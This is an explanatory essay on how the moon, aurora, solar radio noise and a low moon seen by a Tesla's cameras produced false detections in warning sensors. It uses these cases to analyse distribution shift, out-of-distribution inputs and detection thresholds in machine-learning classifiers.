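# Natural phenomena that fooled early-warning sensors, and distribution shift in machine learning

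## How a warning system classifies and what distribution shift means

Radars and satellites that watch for missile or air attack have at times reported natural phenomena as threats: echoes from the moon, the aurora, radio noise from the sun, sunlight reflected off clouds, and flocks of birds. This raises the question of whether a radar that reports the moon as missiles fails in the same way as a neural network that mislabels an unfamiliar image. Neural networks are programs that derive their rules from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. The central term in research on the mistakes they make after a change of surroundings is *distribution shift*, which means a difference between the inputs and answers that a system's makers prepared it for and those it meets in use.

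Borrowing the term for old radars is easy. Whether it explains anything depends on what the equipment did with the signal, step by step.

### From signal to alarm

A *warning sensor* is a radar or satellite whose processed output is meant to report an attack. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, describe an early example, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). The United States began operating it in 1960 at Thule in Greenland and later extended it to Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales Moor in Britain. Its specification required it to detect missiles up to 4,800 km away, judge the threat, predict the point of impact and send the result to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado.

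A warning system's sensors can pick up energy from the wrong source before the system has classified anything. A BMEWS surveillance radar sent out pulses at 440 MHz and received signals near that frequency. Missiles return echoes, but so do satellites, meteor trails and the aurora, and engineers call such real but unwanted echoes *clutter*. Radio noise from the sky or the receiver itself is present even without a pulse. Warning satellites transmit nothing and measure infrared radiation, which rocket exhaust and many other sources emit. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation). The instruction, which may since have been replaced, lists aurora, solar glare and interference as the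 background from which a sensor must pick out a launch.

The receiver then sorts the signal by Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by a target moving towards or away from the radar. Engineers modelled the BMEWS receiver on the Millstone Hill radar in Massachusetts, which had two receivers with 125 filters each. Each filter responded to a narrow band of shifts. A circuit picked the filter with the strongest output and sent its number to the computer, along with the echo's strength, range and direction. A radar generally registers a detection when the output exceeds a threshold, and noise can exceed it by chance. Engineers also use *gating*, which discards signals by a fixed rule on range, speed, frequency or time. A gate can discard the signal from a real missile, or let through a signal from something else that satisfies the rule.

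The computer joins successive detections into a *track*, treats the track as one moving object, and fits a trajectory to it. If it joins echoes from unrelated things, it produces a path that no object followed. The 2011 instruction uses the term "double release" for the opposite error, in which one site reports a single missile under two track numbers.

The next step is the threat test, in which a program works out where the object is heading and whether that endangers anyone. Strategic Command's instruction calls this step *discrimination*, meaning the separation of missile events that threaten American interests from those that do not. Missile-defence engineers use the same word for telling one object in flight from another. *Sensors and Command and Control*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the upgraded early-warning radars have little ability to discriminate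 in this second sense. They work at ultra-high frequency, which covers large areas with little power but gives a less sharp picture than higher bands. The threat test therefore depends much more on where an object is and how it moves than on what it looks like, so anything whose computed motion matches a missile's will pass.

Last, the system sends a message and people assess it. BMEWS transmitted its warnings automatically, but NORAD's staff had to confirm an alert by telephone with the radar site before it went to the president or the bomber force. To prevent accidental releases, the 2011 instruction requires an operator in the regional warning system to take two separate actions to release an event message in peacetime, though the site commander may relax this rule in a crisis. For strategic warning, it relies on *dual phenomenology*, the detection of one launch by both infrared and radar,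 because something that disturbs one often doesn't affect the other. The people assessing a warning can use knowledge that didn't come from the sensors, but they can also believe a false track or explain away a real one.

### The price of a lower threshold

Let s be the strength of a signal and τ the threshold. The probability of a false alarm at this step is P(s > τ | no missile), and the probability of a miss is P(s ≤ τ | missile). Raising τ makes false alarms less likely and misses more likely.

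For the simplest kind of receiver noise, whose power follows an exponential distribution with mean N, the chance of a false detection in any one measurement is e^(−τ/N), where τ is the detection threshold. A threshold of 13.8 times the mean noise gives one false detection in a million measurements. A radar that examines a million combinations of direction, range and speed in each scan would still produce about one per scan, which is a good reason to wait for a track before reporting anything. The one-in-a-million rate also holds only for the noise that the engineers assumed. If the noise power doubles and the threshold stays the same, the rate rises to one in a thousand.

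Strategic Command's instruction describes the same trade-off. Staff can adjust the rate of anomalous reports for each warning role, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missiles in a regional war have short flight times, so theatre commanders adopted "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. In that system a false report calls for an immediate cancellation message, while a missed missile counts as "mission failure".

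The instruction calls for warning of an attack on North America to be both timely and unambiguous. Hayes reads this as a demand that strategic warning be nearly error-free, which is hard to reconcile with the admission that anomalous reports will never disappear. A more workable reading is that strategic warning relies on second sensors and people to filter out some false detections, because a threshold high enough to exclude them all would also exclude some missiles. Only better information (a sharper radar, a longer look, an independent sensor) reduces false alarms and missed missiles at the same time.

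### Classifiers built by hand and by training

A *classifier* is any procedure, learned or designed by hand, that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of answers. The BMEWS chain is a classifier whose input x is a set of radar measurements and whose answer y is a level of threat or none. It gets from x to y using filters, thresholds and trajectory equations that engineers worked out in advance. The image classifiers in Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, are networks that turn an image into one number per category. A formula called softmax converts those numbers into shares that add up to one, and the category with the largest share is the answer. People often read that share as the network's confidence, but it may not match the network's accuracy. How closely the two match is called the network's *calibration*.

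A learned classifier gets its behaviour from its training examples. Statisticians treat these as draws from a probability distribution, the *training distribution*, and most models are built on the assumption that later inputs come from the same distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

A hand-built system instead has *design assumptions*, which are its engineers' expectations about its inputs, built into hardware and rules. A clear example is the AN/FPS-17, a radar that the United States put in Turkey in the mid-1950s to observe Soviet missile tests. A full set would have been 100 Doppler filters, but the builders used 18, which Stone and Banner report was enough to cover the returns they expected. A target with a speed outside the expected range had no filter of its own.

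Some design assumptions were based on measurements. Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT institute that developed much of BMEWS, used the Millstone radar to study how echoes from meteors and the aurora affected detection and the false-alarm rate, so the designers knew about both kinds of echo. Because the engineers had no hostile missiles to observe, they tested Millstone and its computer on rockets launched from Cape Canaveral.

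Design assumptions are an imperfect parallel to a training distribution. A distribution gives a probability to every input, whereas design assumptions are mostly ranges and lists without probabilities. An engineer can also deliberately allow for something that nobody has yet observed. Anyone who says that the input distribution changed for a 1960 radar therefore has to reconstruct the earlier distribution.

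### What can shift

Let p(x, y) be the probability that an input x occurs with the correct answer y. *Distribution shift* means that this joint probability differs between when the system is built and when it is used, so p_build(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y). We can factor the joint probability as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y), and some kinds of shift are easiest to define by which factor changes.

Suppose a supermarket scale uses a camera to identify the fruit on its pan, and its makers trained it on apples, pears and oranges in one shop. If the scale is moved to a shop abroad, where the lighting, fruit varieties and customers are different, the joint distribution shifts in several ways at once, as it usually does in practice.

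In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. If the shop swaps its white lamps for yellow ones, every picture changes, but the apples in them are still apples. The change can cause errors because training tested the scale's rule only on the pictures that were common at the time. A rule that was correct for every possible picture would not be affected. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024), a study of satellite imagery, describes a special case called *subpopulation shift*, in which the groups within the data stay the same and their proportions change. A season or region that was scarce in the training images may be common later. For the scale, the scarce group might be russet apples, which were one apple in a hundred during training and fill half the shelf in November.

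In *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. For example, the shop starts to sell far more apples than pears, though each apple looks as it did before. This changes the best answer for an ambiguous fruit. If a pear is twice as likely as an apple to produce a certain greenish picture, the odds are two to one for pear when the two sell equally. They become two to one for apple once apples outsell pears four to one.

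*Semantic shift* occurs when inputs belong to none of the classifier's categories. If a customer puts a mango on the scale, which has no category for mangoes, every answer it can give is wrong. Researchers call such an input *near-OOD* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution) if it resembles familiar inputs, as a quince resembles a pear, and *far-OOD* if it does not, as with a bunch of keys.

Software has more trouble detecting an unfamiliar type of input when it resembles a familiar one. Ekim and colleagues trained networks on nine of ten types of land cover in European satellite images, then tried to detect the tenth. A common measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their detector reached 1.00 when the missing class was seas and lakes, but only 0.56 when it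 was highways, probably because roads look too much like rivers. They call all of these shifts "near" because the images come from the same satellite source, and reserve "far" for changes such as a different satellite or type of sensor.

Authors also disagree on the other terms. Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" for both a change in proportions and the arrival of a new category. For warning sensors, the two need separate names, because a right answer is always available after a change in proportions but may not be when a new category arrives.

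Whether an unforeseen input has a right answer depends on how someone drew the categories. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, which puts steak, rice and cats in the same category. A warning sensor with only two answers, attack and no attack, has a similar catch-all. The moon belongs under "no attack", so a right answer exists, and an unforeseen moon echo would count as covariate shift. If the sensor's answers are instead missile, satellite, meteor and aurora, the moon is a new category, even though the echo is the same.

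### Out-of-distribution inputs, anomalies and ordinary errors

An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a source other than the one engineers built the classifier for or trained it on. A quince is out-of-distribution for a a classifier built for apples and pears, even if it looks just like an average pear on camera. An *anomaly* is an input unlike most others, whatever its source. Li and colleagues point out that an anomaly may come from a thinly populated region of the training distribution itself, in which case nothing has shifted. A very knobbly apple from the usual orchard is an example.

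Many mistakes involve neither and are ordinary errors on familiar data. A classifier may label a pale green apple "pear" because the two fruits can look alike, even when the apple comes from the usual supplier and sits under the usual lamps. Li and colleagues observe that classifiers are often uncertain about such familiar inputs and can be confident about unfamiliar ones. For example, a network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the picture contains features that distinguish the two animals. A low confidence score is therefore weak evidence that an input is out-of-distribution.

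Papers also differ in how they use these terms. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, assigns semantic shift to OOD detection and covariate shift to anomaly detection, while *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) divides anomaly detection into a "sensory" branch for covariate shift and a "semantic" branch for new categories. According to Yang and colleagues, most OOD researchers try to detect only semantic shift, reasoning that a good classifier should handle changes in appearance. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where they say a model should decline any input that differs from its training data.

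Missile warning is surely one of the exceptions. A familiar kind of echo at an unfamiliar strength can set off an alarm as readily as a new kind of object can, so definitions by origin and by rarity suit the historical cases better than a scheme that ties each term to one sort of shift. Applying these definitions requires evidence from outside the sensor, because a single strange reading looks the same whether it is a rare draw from the old distribution or the first from a new one. To tell which it is, an investigator has to know where the signal came from, how often such signals had reached the sensor before, and what the engineers had allowed for. For a false alarm several decades old, what the engineers had allowed for can be the hardest to find out.

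## The 1960 moon echo as an input the designers did not allow for

On 5 October 1960, within a week of the Thule radars entering service, the rising moon set off an alarm at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's study for the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, summarises the requirement that the Air Force issued for the system in November 1957, a month after the launch of Sputnik. The system had to operate in all weathers and reject false alarms from meteors and "atmospheric phenomena", but the summary does not mention the moon. Whether this omission explains the alarm depends on how the radar measured distance and which part of the processing went wrong.

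### How a distant echo appears close

A pulse radar finds distance by timing. A pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives t seconds after its pulse left comes from a distance of ct/2. If the pulses are all alike, nothing in an echo shows which pulse produced it, and the receiver times every echo from the latest pulse. The answer is right for any object whose echo returns before the next pulse leaves. With f pulses a second, that covers distances up to

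r_u = c / (2f),

which engineers call the *unambiguous range*. An echo from farther away appears at the distance left over after subtracting r_u as many times as it will go:

r_shown = r mod r_u.

Thule's four search radars were AN/FPS-50s. ARMSNET's *AN/FPS-50*, an entry in an online equipment database, gives their rate as 27 pulses a second. The figure is unofficial but fits the BMEWS specification, because a radar that has to measure distances up to 4,800 km without ambiguity can send at most 31 pulses a second.

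At 27 pulses a second, a pulse leaves every 37 milliseconds and the unambiguous range is about 5,550 km. The moon is 384,400 km away on average, so its echo takes 2.56 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent another 69 pulses, and the receiver measures the echo's delay from the last of them. This subtracts 69 unambiguous ranges, or about 383,070 km, from the moon's distance. The moon therefore appears about 1,330 km away, well inside the region the radar was built to watch.

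The figure of 1,330 km is only an illustration, because small changes in the inputs change it greatly. The average distance is measured to the moon's centre, but the echo starts at the near surface, 1,740 km closer. Correcting for this gives an apparent distance of about 5,150 km. If the true rate was 27.1 pulses a second, the original calculation gives 2,750 km. The moon's distance also varies by some 50,000 km, or nine unambiguous ranges, so over a month the moon can appear at any distance the radar can show. ARMSNET lists a maximum displayed range of 5,000 km and pulses lasting 2 milliseconds. If the receiver was off during each pulse, it missed echoes that appeared to come from the first 300 km, and the display covered about 85% of the possible apparent distances.

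The echo was also strong enough to detect. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object at the moon's distance returns about 40 million times less power than the same object at 4,800 km, the limit of the BMEWS specification. But the moon reflects radar about as well as a perfect reflector of some 660 billion square metres, which is 7% of the area of its disc. Its echo would therefore be around 16,000 times as strong as that of a one-square-metre target at 4,800 km. The real ratio was lower, because the radar's beam was slightly narrower than the moon and each pulse lit only part of the moon's depth at a time. Even so, anyone who had put the moon into the standard radar equation would have expected an echo.

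The design, with its low pulse rate, thus relied on the assumption that nothing beyond 5,550 km would return a detectable echo. The assumption held for missiles and for the satellites of the time, nearly all of which flew low, but not for the moon.

### What went wrong after the range measurement

Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, attributes the error entirely to the range measurement. Holmes ran the BMEWS project before he led NASA's effort to land people on the moon. According to Time, he worked out the cause at home from a description over the telephone, and the echoes looked on the screens exactly as echoes from much nearer missiles might have. If so, no later processing step could have distinguished the two, and the classifier's output was reasonable given the incorrect range.

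A false distance doesn't make the moon move like a missile, though. Each AN/FPS-50 swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. The lower fan gave the first warning, and an object's passage through the upper one supplied the second position that the computer needed to work out a trajectory. A missile 3,000 km away and climbing at 3 km a second would take about a minute to get from one fan to the other. Ray reports that the moon took 20 minutes. An object that really was 1,330 km away would in that time have risen about 80 km, at some 65 metres a second, roughly the speed of a light aircraft, while more than 200 km above the ground. No ballistic missile flies like that. (Twenty minutes is itself hard to square with the sky at Thule, where the moon climbs at most about 3.5 degrees an hour. A longer gap would look even less like a missile.)

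The echo's Doppler shift also did not match a missile's. The earth's rotation and the moon's orbit change the distance between Thule and the moon by less than 200 metres a second. An intercontinental missile heading for North America approaches at several kilometres a second for much of its flight.

Gene McManus, a former technician at Thule, makes the same point in *BMEWS* (1996), his memoir of the site. He writes that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings did not fit the model of a real threat, but that the volume of returns overwhelmed the computer, which sent thousands of threat warnings to NORAD. On this account, the warnings resulted from overload rather than a flaw in the threat test.

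McManus does not explain why data that failed the test produced threat warnings. The computer may have joined unrelated echoes into tracks. A thousand echoes in one sweep and a thousand in the next can form a million pairs. If one pair in ten thousand happened to match the speed and direction of a missile, the computer would report a hundred false missiles. That would fit his description, but no record from 1960 confirms it.

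His account of the alarm also seems to be second-hand. He arrived with the technicians for the tracking radar, and construction of that radar began only in the month of the alarm. He says the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's later underground headquarters, closed for several hours, but in 1960 the operations centre was in a three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base. He is more reliable on the equipment he worked beside afterwards.

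Ray's history is the source closest to the event. He wrote it for the command that took over Thule in 1962, and he cites the final report of the contractor, RCA, and the command's own half-yearly histories. In his account, the moonrise triggered alarm level five, then the highest, but NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues also report that there were no impact points in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, but they mention echoes in only one fan, while Ray describes them in both. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) relies on their study for its statement that people quickly understood the report to be false.

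So two outputs of the same system disagreed. The alarm level was wrong, and because it graded the threat, the error was one of classification. The system made no impact prediction because the computer had no second position from which to calculate a path until the moon reached the upper fan, not because the trajectory program had rejected the moon. For the first minute or so, the lack of a prediction meant little. After several minutes, it was good evidence against a missile, which would have crossed the upper fan long before.

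This also limits how much Time's version can explain. Its account of the range error is physically correct, and the first few echoes may well have been impossible to tell from a missile's, but twenty minutes of echoes could be told apart from a missile's.

### The moon gate

Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that RCA's engineers found a remedy within a few weeks of the alarm, whose strength he gives as a "certainty of 99.9 percent". McManus describes a device called the "Moon Gater", which shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half. Operators turned it on when astronomers' tables showed that the moon would rise in one of the radar's sectors.

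The gate makes sense if the transmitter changed frequency at the same moment, a detail McManus omits. A missile's echo returns within 37 milliseconds, when the receiver is nearly always still on the frequency of the original pulse. At 27 pulses a second, a frequency change cuts off the echo of only about one pulse in forty. An echo from the moon arrives 2.56 seconds after its pulse. By then the frequency has changed once or twice, so the receiver's filters block the echo.

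It is unclear how many frequencies the gate used, but two would not have been enough at that timing. About 70% of the moon's echoes would return after exactly two changes, when a receiver that alternated between two frequencies would be back on the original frequency. Three frequencies in rotation would block all of them. Either the gate had at least three frequencies or the interval was not quite as McManus remembered it.

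The gate slightly detuned the receiver. McManus recalls that while it was on, lights in the monitoring room routinely turned from green to yellow, the colour for a marginal component. A detuned receiver loses part of every signal, so the gate prevented a false alarm but slightly raised the chance of missing a real target. Because the moon's movements are predictable, operators could limit that loss to the hours when they needed the gate.

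The repair left the ambiguity in range. An echo from an object 50,000 km away would return after a third of a second and pass through the gate nearly 80% of the time. The engineers had built a filter for one delay, and so for one known object. Ray writes that the fix kept the moon's returns from reaching the computer, which means the rules for grading threats could stay as they were.

Other false alarms followed, and each cause needed its own fix. Vehicles driving near the reflectors caused electrical interference, and so did the signal generators technicians used to maintain the receivers. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans at Thule and Clear, until engineers installed another modification in July 1961.

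### Which kind of shift it was

BMEWS reported alarm levels and predicted impact areas, so it classified inputs by level of threat rather than type of object. The moon was therefore an unforeseen kind of harmless input rather than a semantic shift, which would require a new category.

The distinction affects how the classifier would need to be repaired. One that grades threats needs only to classify the moon as harmless, while one that names objects needs a new category or a way to decline to answer. The moon gate did none of these and would have worked equally well in front of either classifier, so it doesn't help us decide which label fits.

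The moon echo is a case of covariate shift only under some definitions of the input x, because covariate shift requires p(y|x) to stay the same. Suppose that x is only the distance and direction on the display. Under the designers' assumptions, a strong echo at 1,330 km could come from a missile, a satellite or a meteor trail. Once the moon can produce the same reading, a smaller share of such readings come from missiles, so p(y|x) has changed. Statisticians often call this *concept shift*. If x also includes the pulse that each echo came from, a moon echo and a missile echo are different inputs. The right answer for each is then fixed and only their frequency has changed, which is covariate shift.

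A classifier that received only the display reading could at best have learned, from thousands of moonrises, how often an echo at that distance and direction was the moon. More training data would not have helped it do better. It would have needed another input, such as Doppler shift, the time between fans or a mark on each pulse. The Thule computer already had Doppler shift and timing, and the moon gate in effect supplied the mark.

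The mismatch in 1960 came from the designers' failure to allow for the moon, which had not changed since 1957 and crosses the Arctic horizon on many days of every month. Satellites are a better example of a world that changed after the design. Only two had reached orbit when the Air Force wrote its requirement in November 1957, but by 1961 there were enough satellites and fragments to keep setting off alarms.

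### Unknown to whom

Wright says that no one had considered the moon when the system was being designed. McManus says, more cautiously, that the engineers had "apparently not considered" it. Radar engineers in general knew that the moon returns echoes. *Radar Reaches Moon* (Radio News, 1946) described how Lieutenant Colonel John DeWitt and his US Army team had detected radar echoes from the moon on 10 January that year, when it was rising, as it was at Thule in 1960. According to *To See the Unseen*, NASA's history of planetary radar, investigators in Hungary also bounced radar waves off the moon in the 1940s.

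By 1960 there was already a theoretical literature on radar echoes from the moon. In *A Theory of Radar Scattering by the Moon*, Senior and Siegel (1960) modelled the moon as a "quasi-smooth" body and compared the power that receivers had measured at different frequencies. The paper appeared in the May-June issue of a National Bureau of Standards journal, about four months before the alarm.

People inside the BMEWS programme may have seen the moon echo months before it reached NORAD. General Electric, which made the AN/FPS-50, put up a prototype in Trinidad in February 1959 to support missile tests, and according to some later accounts this radar picked up the moon in early 1960. The nearest supporting evidence is Millman and Rose's *Radar Reflections From the Moon at 425 Mc/S* (1963), whose title gives the frequency that ARMSNET lists for the AN/FPS-50. The 1963 publication date does not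 establish when the measurements took place or whether the people who wrote Thule's software heard about them, so the Trinidad story remains unverified.

The designers' profession already knew about radio echoes from the moon, so Wright's statement is too broad if it means that nobody could have foreseen this one. It is believable if it means that nobody wrote that knowledge into the warning computer's rules. Learned classifiers can have the same gap, because a fact that every engineer on the project knows has no effect on a network unless it gets into the training examples or the surrounding code.

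### A moon that passed for a traffic light

In July 2021 Jordan Nelson, a Tesla owner, posted a video on Twitter of his car's driver-assistance display. The display repeatedly drew a yellow traffic light ahead of the car, where a low, yellowish moon was in the sky. Nelson wrote that the car kept trying to slow down. The video shows what appeared on the display, but not the scores that the network gave to its possible answers or how much of any braking came from the supposed light.

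A single camera image does not establish how far away an object is, much as the train of identical radar pulses at Thule did not, so a very large, remote object and a small, near one can produce the same signal. The moon, for example, is about half a degree across, as is a 30-centimetre signal lamp seen from 33 metres. In both cases, motion distinguishes the two kinds of object. The image of a real lamp grows as the car approaches, while the moon's stays the same size.

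The Tesla case is a weaker example of an out-of-distribution input than the radar case, though. Cars with cameras often drive under the moon, so Tesla's training images may well have included it. If so, the moon may have been rare in the training data, or the system may have made an ordinary error in telling two bright yellow discs apart. Settling this would require the training set, which Tesla has not published.

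Tesla has also changed the software substantially since then. According to its release notes, version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets with a single network trained on video clips. Nelson's video shows the earlier design, so it doesn't indicate how often later versions mistake the moon for a traffic light.

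## Aurora and solar radio noise as changes in the background

The moon is a single object, and a filter matched to the delay of its echo was enough to remove the echo. The aurora fills a region of the sky with echoes, while the sun raises the noise in the receiver. Both change the background against which the radar has to detect a missile's echo, so a threshold set for the old background may no longer work. Radar engineers had encountered both before the first BMEWS site opened.

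### How the aurora returns an echo

An aurora forms where electrons from the space around the earth strike the upper atmosphere, mostly about 100 km up. The collisions ionise the air, knocking electrons off its molecules and leaving a thin, electrically charged gas. Currents in this gas produce ripples in the density of free electrons. *Observation and theory of the radar aurora*, a dissertation based on measurements in northern Sweden, attributes radar echoes from the aurora to these ripples.

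Each free electron scatters a little of any radio wave that reaches it. In a smooth gas, the scattered waves mostly cancel. Where the density rises and falls at intervals of half the radar's wavelength, they add up in the direction of the radar. At 440 MHz, the frequency of BMEWS, the wavelength is 68 cm, so the interval is 34 cm.

The ripples are stretched along the earth's magnetic field, so they return the most power to a beam that crosses the field at a right angle. *Magnetic aspect angle effects in radar aurora at 48.5 MHz* reports that at three degrees from the right angle, each further degree cut the echo's power by about 13 decibels, a factor of 20. Studies at ultra-high frequency had found a similar drop.

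A beam 3.5 degrees above the horizon reaches a height of 105 km about 840 km from the radar, and a beam at 7 degrees reaches it at about 620 km. Auroral echoes from these distances return long before the next BMEWS pulse, so they appear at their true range, unlike the moon's echo. They can also appear in both of the radar's fans, and a computer could then join the two positions into a false track.

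The Doppler shift separates aurora from most missiles. Auroral echoes typically indicate speeds of a few hundred metres a second, because the ripples move with the drifting gas. Millstone Hill's two-millisecond pulses could distinguish speeds about 170 metres a second apart, so the aurora falls within a few filters of zero and a missile approaching at 6 km a second falls about 35 filters away. But a missile flying across the beam has little speed towards the radar, so a rule that discarded all slow echoes would sometimes discard a missile. According to *Spectral characteristics of UHF radar aurora*, auroral echoes mostly have a single peak in frequency. A circuit that passes on only the strongest filter's output would therefore give the computer one definite speed, as it would for a solid object.

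### What the engineers had measured

Bagaryatskii (1961), in *Radar Reflections from Aurorae*, dates the first observations of radar echoes from aurorae to shortly before the Second World War. Those observations used wavelengths of several metres, and measurements near the BMEWS frequency came later. *The Occurrence and Characteristics of Radar Auroral Echoes* describes two radars in Ottawa, at 488 and 944 MHz, that ran almost continuously from May 1959 to April 1961 and recorded the time, strength, range and frequency spectrum of the echoes. The BMEWS site at Thule entered service in the middle of that period.

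Lincoln Laboratory's Millstone radar also measured auroral echoes. A twin radar opened at Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, in June 1959, and according to Stone and Banner, Canada's defence researchers used it to study the aurora. In another experiment, a station in Alaska bounced signals off the moon to receivers at Ottawa and Millstone to find out how an auroral disturbance affected signals passing through it. The results came out in 1960, the same year the moon's echo set off the alarm at NORAD.

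A short series of measurements can miss the strongest auroras. In 1968 Bell Laboratories, Western Electric and Lincoln Laboratory used the Prince Albert radar to observe aurora at angles between 4.5 and 16 degrees from the most favourable one, but did not publish the results openly. *A statistical study of UHF auroral backscatter at large magnetic aspect angle* (Moorcroft, 1996) reanalysed them. The largest echoes were much stronger than earlier estimates for the same angles, but Moorcroft found the two consistent after allowing for the length of the experiment. Strong echoes also weakened less with angle than faint ones did. An engineer who assumed the average rate of weakening would therefore have underestimated the strong echoes at large angles, which were the most likely to cause trouble.

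### A nuisance with its own filter

The best-described aurora filter is from a later radar, the US Army's Perimeter Acquisition Radar (PAR) in North Dakota, which was part of the Safeguard anti-missile system and worked near 450 MHz. Its software defined an "auroral exclusion volume", the part of the sky where the aurora forms, and a range gate discarded every echo from inside it. Such a gate also discards a missile's echoes while it is in that volume.

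Alley, Brown and Mitchell (1976), in *PAR Auroral Study, Volume VI*, found that a strong aurora could cause detections despite the gate. An antenna also sends and receives weakly outside its main beam, through *sidelobes*, but the processor assigns every echo to the direction of the main beam. PAR's most troublesome sidelobe was 33 decibels weaker than the main beam on both transmission and reception, so an echo through it was 66 decibels weaker, a factor of four million. The detection threshold was 10 decibels above the noise, so an aurora could cause a detection through this sidelobe only if its echo in the main beam would be at least 76 decibels above the noise.

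On the night of 31 March 1976, the aurora reached about 101 decibels. A false image of it appeared at heights between 200 and 350 km, above the exclusion volume, where the gate did not apply. The sidelobes may have produced as many as 800 detections in one 28-second scan. PAR also had a reference antenna to catch such echoes, and its processor rejected any signal stronger there than in the main antenna. But the reference antenna was too weak in some directions, and three sidelobes could reach the aurora in those directions.

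Alley and colleagues considered it possible, but unlikely, that the radar would track such echoes and mistake them for a threat. They worried more that the echoes would overload the computer, which is also how McManus explains the moon alarm at Thule. PAR also raised its threshold automatically when false detections multiplied, which made it less sensitive to every target.

An aurora inside the exclusion volume is known clutter because the engineers expected it and had written a rule for it. The ghost came from the same source, but its strength and apparent height were outside what the rule covered. It is better described as part of a rare subpopulation of auroral echoes that the gate handled badly than as an out-of-distribution input in the sense used here. The moon differs because the BMEWS rules did not allow for it at any strength.

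Engineers can know about a source of clutter without knowing its probability distribution. *Auroral-clutter predictions for Fylingdales, England* calls auroral clutter practically impossible to describe statistically, because too many factors control it, and instead uses a computer model based on physics and measurements. The model can predict echoes for a site without the years of local examples that a learned classifier would normally need.

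There seems to be no documented case of the aurora causing an attack alarm. The early false alarms that Ray describes at Thule and Clear came from the moon, electrical interference and satellites. The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that the filters worked, because much about these radars stayed secret for decades and an alarm that staff dismissed within minutes might have left little record.

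### What the sun adds to a receiver

The sun emits radio noise at all the frequencies that warning radars use. When the sun is in the beam or in a sidelobe, this noise enters the receiver continuously. Because it is not an echo and has no range, it raises the power in every range cell (one step of distance) along that direction. It also covers a wide band of frequencies, so it raises the output of all the Doppler filters together.

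Astronomers measure this noise in *solar flux units*, each equal to 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz. Suppose a dish the size of Millstone's, 84 feet across, collects 55% of the power that falls on it, and the receiver's own noise matches that of an object at 500 kelvin. About half a unit in the main beam would then double the noise. A quiet sun delivers a few tens of units at these frequencies, so it would raise the noise at least fiftyfold in the main beam and could double it through a sidelobe one-fiftieth as sensitive.

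The sun's position is as predictable as the moon's, so operators can expect this part of the noise, but they can't predict solar radio bursts the same way. In *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues report that observers at the Sagamore Hill observatory in Massachusetts recorded a peak of 373,000 units at 606 MHz on 23 May 1967. Nobody measured the burst at 440 MHz, but Knipp and colleagues consider an extremely high level there virtually certain. If the burst was as strong at 440 MHz as at 606 MHz, it would have raised the noise in the imaginary receiver about 77-fold, even through a sidelobe with one ten-thousandth of the main beam's sensitivity.

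### A threshold that follows the noise

The false-alarm probability e^(−τ/N), where τ is the threshold, applies to noise whose power is exponentially distributed with mean N. Alley and colleagues measured the noise on PAR with the transmitter off and the receiver pointed at quiet sky. Its amplitude followed a Rayleigh distribution, which means its power was exponentially distributed.

A fixed threshold of 13.8N, which gives one false alarm in a million measurements, gives one in a thousand if the noise doubles. More generally, if the noise grows k-fold, a false-alarm probability of p becomes p^(1/k). The probability rises steeply because the threshold is far out in the tail of the distribution.

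An *adaptive threshold* avoids this because the radar measures the noise and keeps τ at a fixed multiple of it. When N doubles, τ doubles too, and the false-alarm probability returns to one in a million. Engineers call this technique constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) processing. The higher threshold also makes weak echoes harder to detect.

The size of that loss depends on the target. Suppose an echo's power varies from pulse to pulse, as it does for a tumbling object, and averages 100 times the original noise. The chance of detecting it is then e^(−τ/(N + S)), where N is the current noise and S is the average echo power. The table gives the results for four noise levels, the last calculated for the 1967 burst in a weak sidelobe.

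| Noise, relative to normal | False alarms, fixed threshold | Detection, fixed threshold | False alarms, adaptive threshold | Detection, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 87% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 87% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 87% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 76% |
| 10 | 1 in 4 | 88% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 28% |
| 77 | 5 in 6 | 92% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

The high detection rates for the fixed threshold in the lower rows are worthless, because almost everything exceeds the threshold whether or not a target is present. An adaptive threshold eliminates the false alarms, but the radar then detects almost no targets. An operator who looked only at the false-alarm rate would think the radar was working normally, so a system like this needs to report its noise level along with its detections.

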